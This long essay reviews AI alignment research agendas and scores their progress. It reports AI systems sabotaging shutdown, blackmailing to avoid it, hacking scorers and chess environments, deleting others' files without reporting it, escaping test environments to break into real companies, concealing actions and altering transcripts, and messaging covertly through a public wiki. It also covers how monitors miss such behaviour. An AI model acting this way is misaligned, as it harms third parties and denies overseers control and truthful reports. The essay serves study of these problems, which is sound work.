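Garrabrant's team also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and finds prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit. The team proved that the algorithm's probabilities become consistent in the long run and that, in a certain sense, it learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable.

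None of this yielded a usable design. The guarantees concern the long run and set no useful limit on how wrong the program may be before then. Simulating all those traders takes far too much computation for any practical problem. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to statements but has no method of choosing actions, and the 2016 paper left questions about counterfactuals unanswered. Chess programmers could turn Shannon's tree into a working program by searching part of it, but nobody has found a comparable way to build a neural network as an approximate logical inductor, or to check whether an existing network is one.

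| MIRI topic | Verdict as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| World models | Open |
| Decision theory | Open: some programs that can read each other's code provably cooperate, but there is no general theory of counterfactuals |
| Logical uncertainty | Solved in a narrower form, which leaves out speed and decisions |
| Trusting a successor | Open: there are partial results for simplified agents, and companies test new models instead of proving anything about them |
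| Accepting correction | Open |
| Specifying values | Solved in a narrower form: models learn much of what people want from examples and ratings, but may not act on it |

The last two verdicts rest partly on the behaviour of language models. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Soares and Fallenstein described this gap between understanding a value and pursuing it.

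### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI changed course in stages. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for machine-learning systems, and mainstream researchers were already interested in many of them. In 2017 MIRI started a separate and mostly secret research programme, which its leaders said in 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication before research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI development. That June it parted ways with the team that had continued the 2014 line of work, explaining that its leaders had become pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published a book arguing for such a halt.

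MIRI based this judgement on the time available and did not conclude that the questions were mistaken. Several members of the team planned to continue independently. Others who work on such theory, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, defend it for reasons similar to those given in 2014. Wentworth argues that a definition that is only roughly right will fail once a powerful system optimises for it. Kosoy argues that we need a mathematical theory of learning agents to know which experimental results will still hold for systems more capable than any yet tested.

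That is a good reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that anyone will find one. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that early work might prove irrelevant. They also expected that engineers might build very capable systems from "poorly understood heuristics" before the theory was ready. Today's language models fit that description well, so the forecast has held up better than the plan, which depended on theorists finishing first.

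### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed systems, rather than on superintelligence. Its running example was a robot that cleans offices.

If such a robot has to move a box across a room, it may knock over a vase that stands in the fastest route. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The team looked for a general penalty on changing the environment and found a flaw in each simple version. If the penalty covers any difference from the starting state, the robot will resist changes that other people make. If it covers only differences from what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the comparison fails when the robot is carrying something heavy, because stopping suddenly would drop it. A standard measure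 of influence also fails because it counts how many outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit.

Researchers improved these penalties in small artificial worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), standard learning agents earned high reward on a grid of squares but failed tasks such as avoiding irreversible changes, because their algorithms weren't designed for those tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) penalised agents for changing their own ability to pursue a second, randomly generated goal. This prevented many side effects, since damage that affects one goal usually affects others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded agents for keeping later tasks possible, but only tasks that would have been possible if the agent had done nothing, so agents had no reason to interfere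 with other people's actions.

Language models made much of this work unnecessary, because they have learned from text that people mind broken vases. Developers now rely on that knowledge and on permissions that limit what an agent can touch, but agents still do damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, 17.2% of which its automatic classifier labels as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about agents that behave well, so the list can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. The verdict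 is "open" because designers still can't rely on agents to avoid damage, even though they no longer have to list everything an agent should leave alone.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing the intended task. If the cleaning robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designer rewards bleach use because good cleaning takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also imagined a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

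Something very similar happened in 2025, when Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

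Amodei and colleagues thought that a full solution would be very difficult, but suggested ten partial remedies. One was the trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that raises an alarm if an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds trip wires to a well-known set of coding tasks. Each task contains a hack that software can detect, so the test needs no human or AI judge, either of which can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues also foresaw that a capable agent may recognise a trip wire and cheat elsewhere.

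The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table shows six of the results, as reported by Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

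| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The wide range among models of the same period suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even at the lowest rate, an agent would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 tasks like these, and other tests have given worse results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so its rates are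 minimums.

Newer models aren't always better. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, and it tested an earlier version than Gray Swan did. Still, a low score on office-style tasks may not carry over to hacking exercises. The verdict on reward hacking is "open".

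### Scalable oversight

The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Asking people about every object would take too much of their time. Amodei and colleagues asked how a system can learn what people want when it can rarely consult them. They proposed starting with simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward in only 10% of attempts, then moving on to video games.

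The most successful answer came a year later from a team that included Amodei and another of the 2016 authors, Paul Christiano. Their method has three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.
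3. The agent trains against the reward model, which can score millions of clips without anyone watching.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training on human feedback then became a standard part of building chatbots.

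It also had a flaw much like those the 2016 paper described. People's ratings are themselves a measure that a system can hack, and they get less reliable as the work gets harder to judge. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

As a result, researchers now use "scalable oversight" mostly for work that is too long or too difficult for people to check, while the 2016 paper was mainly concerned with the time and money that checking takes. One proposal for difficult work is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who had not read a story answered questions about it with 88% accuracy after a debate between models that had read it, compared with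 60% without any help. But these judges lacked only the text, and they might do worse when they lack the skill to follow the argument.

Companies already need such help. After Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. A first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. One person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 750 working years, so Claude reviewed them. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as a simulation.

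The verdict is "solved in a narrower form". When people can easily tell good work from bad, a small number of their judgements can guide a very large amount of training. The solution doesn't cover work that people can't judge.

### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping techniques, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the difference between dangerous and safe ways of learning by comparing buying a tiger with buying a book about tigers.

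Safe exploration was the most studied of the five problems in 2016, and engineers already had several ways to handle it. A drone can practise high above the ground, where a person or a backup program has time to recover it, and a robot can practise in simulation. Later researchers trained agents to maximise reward while keeping the expected number of accidents below a set limit, and built standard tests for such methods.

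Language models have mostly learned about accidents by reading many descriptions of them. Developers then train the models on tasks in closed software environments, where mistakes should have no outside effect. This protection fails if the environment isn't really closed. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents were cheating, as in the board-game example, but this time they harmed another company.

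The verdict is "solved in a narrower form" for systems that can learn from text or in an environment that really is closed. The verdict doesn't cover systems that must learn in the physical world, and it depends on people configuring the environment correctly.

### Changed conditions

A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues argued that a system facing conditions unlike those of its training should often perform well anyway, and should detect when it is performing badly.

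One method they reviewed gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of a system's training photographs but half of the photographs it processes in use. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each day photograph a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The method fails if the training data contain no night scenes, and it becomes unreliable if they contain very few. It also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, which nobody can check from unlabelled data.

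Developers have improved performance mainly by training on so much data that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. The second requirement has proved harder, and Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows why. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins, all in exercises run in the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company (Anthropic). In August it found the fourth among test runs that the review had missed. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

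- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records.
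- *An internal research model* broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. It usually carried on when researchers re-ran the incident, so stopping may have been luck.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic now describes the problem behind these accidents as biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Its first explanation, since withdrawn, was that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. That would have made the accidents a clear case of changed conditions, in which a system trained on exercises fails to notice that it has left them. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but its behaviour hardly changed when researchers edited the record to strengthen the evidence of a real network. The model stopped only when the evidence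 was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real.

The 2016 paper distinguished systems with the wrong objective from systems with the right objective that misinterpret their situation. Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its pursuit of the objective seems to have affected how it interpreted the situation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates may not apply to real systems. The verdict on changed conditions is "open".

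### What held up and what the paper missed

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed mostly robots and game-playing agents, but it based its concern on three trends that did not depend on either: more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex environments and more autonomy. For several years, language models seemed to depart from these trends, because they learned mainly by predicting text and were then used to answer questions. Developers later used reinforcement learning heavily to improve the models' reasoning and turned them into agents that work for hours on real computers. The problems described in the paper then appeared in these agents, which is good evidence that it had identified general causes.

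The agendas contained much less about groups of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with no record of teammates' attempts. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that catches one agent cheating may therefore have to keep the others from seeing what it did.

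Groups of agents have also found unexpected ways to communicate. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for programmers as a message board (Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE (2026), *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*). OpenAI had known for weeks but said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled cases already made public (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also communicated and collaborated beforehand.

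The paper discussed deception only briefly, in examples such as a robot that hides from people so they can't show it new messes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

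Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made a different criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They examined failures of AI systems already in use and found that the vocabulary of 2016 described some of what had gone wrong, but left out much of how organisations build, install and supervise such systems. In a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, for example, Uber's self-driving software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which is a problem of changed conditions. But the company had also disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Older branches of engineering have long studied human and organisational failures like these.

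Andrus and colleagues similarly argued that AI safety researchers considered society mainly when human survival was at stake. That criticism is fairer to MIRI's agenda than to the 2016 paper, which deliberately avoided such scenarios. Later events fit Raji and Dobbe's criticism better. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. None of the instructions had told Claude which systems were off limits.

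But better engineering would not have been enough in every case. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

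## Alignment agendas since 2023: deadlines and newly proposed fields

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The agendas of 2014 and 2016 had set no deadline, and those after Superalignment have mostly been vaguer about dates. It is too early to fully score any agenda since 2023, but not too early to examine what each promised and how it could fail.

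| Agenda | Aim | Deadline | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (OpenAI, 2023) | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Experts in machine learning and safety remain unconvinced |
| Interpretability (Anthropic, 2025) | Reliably detect most problems in models | 2027 | Tools that look inside models keep missing serious problems |
| Character training (Anthropic, 2026) | Teach models the reasons for good behaviour, so that it carries over to new situations | None | Trained models behave no better in situations unlike their training |
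| Legal alignment (2026) | Use legal rules, methods and concepts to guide AI | None | Models guided this way break the law, or find harmful loopholes, as often as others |

Only OpenAI stated its own test. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the aims.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to let it align stronger systems. The first such researcher would itself have to be aligned, which OpenAI divided into three steps:

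1. Train it with a method that works even on tasks people find hard to judge, for example by having other AI systems help with the judging.
2. Validate it by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods catch them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the pledged amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total.

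OpenAI seems never to have given the team even the share of computing power it had promised. Fortune reported this in May 2024, citing unnamed sources. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it.

The team's best-known paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues in December 2023, studied a problem that people will face if they have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, the researchers had a small model label examples and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

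(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment training. A small model's mistakes may differ from those people would make when supervising a superintelligence.

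Three papers from 2024 covered other parts of the plan. One team trained a model to criticise computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human experts in 63% of cases, although it also reported some bugs that did not exist. Another team extracted 16 million patterns from inside GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's internal signals with versions rebuilt from these patterns, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the patterns left out a good deal. The third team found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check, and that training it to convince a smaller model as well made them easier to follow.

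Much of the work moved to Anthropic, which Leike joined in May 2024. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude acted as a researcher on the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, looking for better ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Kirchner had been on OpenAI's team. The three researchers built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the results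 on public benchmarks and tried again.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained towards, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents with human ideas did not help. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it matches their best methods against what people produced in a working day. Anthropic also cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

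The automated researcher counts as "solved in a narrower form". It can fix failures that a benchmark measures, but the study left out the tasks people find hard to supervise, which were the reason for OpenAI's plan. The main goal is "open", with seven months left. OpenAI said a solution should include evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community. No solution has convinced that community, and the company no longer has the team that was supposed to produce one.

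### Interpretability

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal that interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This goal is hard to score because calculating the share of problems detected requires a full list of a model's problems, which nobody has. The closest substitute is to plant problems in a model and count how many an investigator finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

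Several research groups have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) that it was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team wanted to choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and to measure progress by experiment. Earlier that year, it had tested sparse autoencoders, then the field's favourite tool for splitting a model's internal signals into readable concepts, and found that they were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical method.

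Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Its long-term agenda had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that companies monitor models largely by reading their written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that researchers increasingly have to work out why a model acted as it did in real incidents.

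The change gives up much of the original ambition, but it may still be compatible with Amodei's goal. A tool might detect deception in a model that nobody fully understands, just as a doctor can detect a disease without fully understanding the body.

Some researchers still think full understanding is within reach. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons in a network have one main job. Many researchers had thought that neurons pack unrelated concepts together, which is why they built sparse autoencoders to separate them. According to Africa's summary (*David Africa's Shortform*, 2026), about 90% of the neurons Cammarata audited in the open model Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds for other models, understanding a whole network may be much easier than people assumed, though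 Africa calls the most optimistic version of this view highly speculative. The idea has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Some methods already work on commercial models. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) put 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the fall to signals for harm and refusal, which together made the model pay less attention to the correct option. When they turned down a single refusal signal, accuracy rose to 93%. This is stronger evidence than an attribution score would be, because they changed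 the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. But the test was simple, and they present it as preliminary.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal state into English. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second has to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the text must contain.

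Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings by independent means. That check matters because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could in principle help the second copy while misleading a human reader. The method also helped automated investigators find what was wrong with models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, which is close to the third step of OpenAI's 2023 plan.

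Other tools are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of the "J-lens", a technique Anthropic introduced in 2026 for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. The original averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar internal states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps a model uses to reach an answer.

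Investigators don't always use interpretability tools when they need them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The tools are also immature for such cases. Henry quotes the DeepMind team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working on long tasks.

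The verdict on Amodei's goal is "open" because researchers can find particular problems in commercial models before release, but nobody has shown that they find most of the problems.

### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy is to train a model on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this and several alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

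| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The small effect in the second row is surprising, because every example in that training set showed the right behaviour. Including good reasons made much more difference than showing good actions alone. The last row is the most important, because the training carried over to a rather different situation with one twenty-eighth of the material. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, while in the tests the AI faces the temptation itself and can act on it.

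The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the conversations, then revised its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

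Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Given tools and a dramatic situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

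Training a model on scenarios like those in a safety test can make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations similar to those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training, did about as well on the blackmail test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training.

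The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe even the better methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. They also can't fully explain why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats. Models answered differently when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believed, which suggests that they had not completely taken on Claude's character. A low score on a staged test may be less informative if the model suspects it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

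Anthropic's later findings are mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which also found that some kinds of training carry over and others do not. The verdict is "open" because nobody can yet reliably predict which kinds will.

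### Legal alignment

Anthropic's constitution raises the question of who should decide how an AI behaves. In January 2026 seventeen researchers from law, computer science and philosophy proposed that law should supply part of the answer. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that companies write the rules their models follow with little public input, while democratic laws come from processes that people can take part in and challenge. They propose three ways to use law:

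- *Its content.* An AI agent that builds a website would respect copyright, for example, whether or not copyright law applies to the agent itself.
- *Its methods of interpretation.* Suppose an agent's instructions tell it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The agent could consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction, as a judge might.
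- *Its structures.* The law of agency limits what an employee may do on an employer's behalf and sometimes requires the employee to ask first. An AI assistant that makes payments could work under similar limits.

The paper ends with nine open questions. Some of them call for experiments, while others are questions of value that no experiment could settle.

| Question | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|
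| How can AI deal with law that is ambiguous, inconsistent or contested? | Partly: they can measure whether legal methods make a model's readings more consistent, but not whether a contested reading is right |
| Are legal rules too lenient or too strict as a target? | Partly: they can count harmful acts that are legal, but must judge which matter |
| Should AI follow unjust laws? | No, this is a moral question |
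| Do laws made for people work for AI? | Partly, for example with simulated markets full of law-abiding agents |
| What makes AI follow the spirit of the law as well as the letter? | Yes, by giving differently trained models the same loopholes |
| What happens to legal alignment if AI helps to make law? | Not yet, except in small simulations |
| Will legal alignment hamper useful applications? | Yes, by comparing the cost and performance of systems with and without it |
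| Can developers or models game the tests? | Yes, with hidden tests and deliberate attempts to cheat |
| Will it work for superintelligence? | Not before such systems exist |

Existing tests mostly cover narrow areas, such as compliance with the GDPR. Kolt and colleagues want tests of what agents do, for instance whether a coding agent fills a website with copyrighted material or first looks for permission. They distinguish this from testing a model's legal knowledge, since a model can pass a bar exam and still commit fraud.

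The most serious difficulty is the open texture of legal terms, which also troubled earlier researchers who tried to turn statutes into programs. Kolt and colleagues reply that all instructions in ordinary language have this problem, and that law at least has courts, precedents and established ways of resolving doubt. This is a fair reason to prefer law to a company's short list of principles, but a model that acts thousands of times a day can't wait for a court to settle each doubtful case.

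Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI would clearly refuse to follow unjust laws such as those that support genocide or slavery, but they warn that an AI that chooses which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law. International human rights might help to decide which laws an AI should refuse to follow, although countries disagree about these rights too. They present legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe behaviour, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

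*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), first written in 2024, makes the philosophical case for comparing alignment to how judges decide cases. Both judges and models have to handle cases that nobody foresaw, using precedents or training data. When past cases allow several answers, a judge turns to principles, and Caputo sees alignment as an attempt to give models something similar.

Caputo pairs two theories of law with two methods of alignment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret past decisions in light of the moral principles that best justify them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Cass Sunstein, by contrast, emphasised that judges can reason by analogy from one case to the next and agree on results without agreeing on a deeper theory. Some alignment researchers similarly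 collect decided cases to guide a model, much as HYPO did with trade-secret disputes in the 1980s.

The comparison is a good source of experiments, but its weakness is that judges are constrained in ways that models are not. A judge must follow binding precedents and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Training data influences a model without binding it, and the reasons a model gives may not be those that produced its answer. Legal alignment therefore needs independent tests of behaviour, even when a model's reasoning closely resembles a judge's.

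Companies may or may not take up the proposal. Claude's original constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version no longer includes such texts. The verdict on the field's questions is "open", as expected for such a new field.

### What is different about alignment research

Ross Anderson studied banks and software companies from a university, and *Gender Shades* tested products that other people had built. Much of today's alignment research is done inside the companies that make the models. Anthropic's page *Alignment* says the company's alignment team studies the risks of AI models and also develops Claude's "ideal persona". Its researchers are therefore partly assessing their own work. They also have access to information that outsiders usually lack, such as the data and methods used to train the models.

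Outsiders have trouble reproducing such research. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's training systems, tests and constitution in ways they haven't documented. Publishing tools helps. Anthropic has released the software for its automated researchers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of their method for open models.

Results reach products much faster than they did in the older fields. Europe took about ten years to adopt the breach-notification law that security economists had recommended. Anthropic published its blackmail findings in June 2025 and has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Useful findings can therefore protect people within months, but mistaken ones can also spread that quickly, before anyone outside the company has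 examined them.

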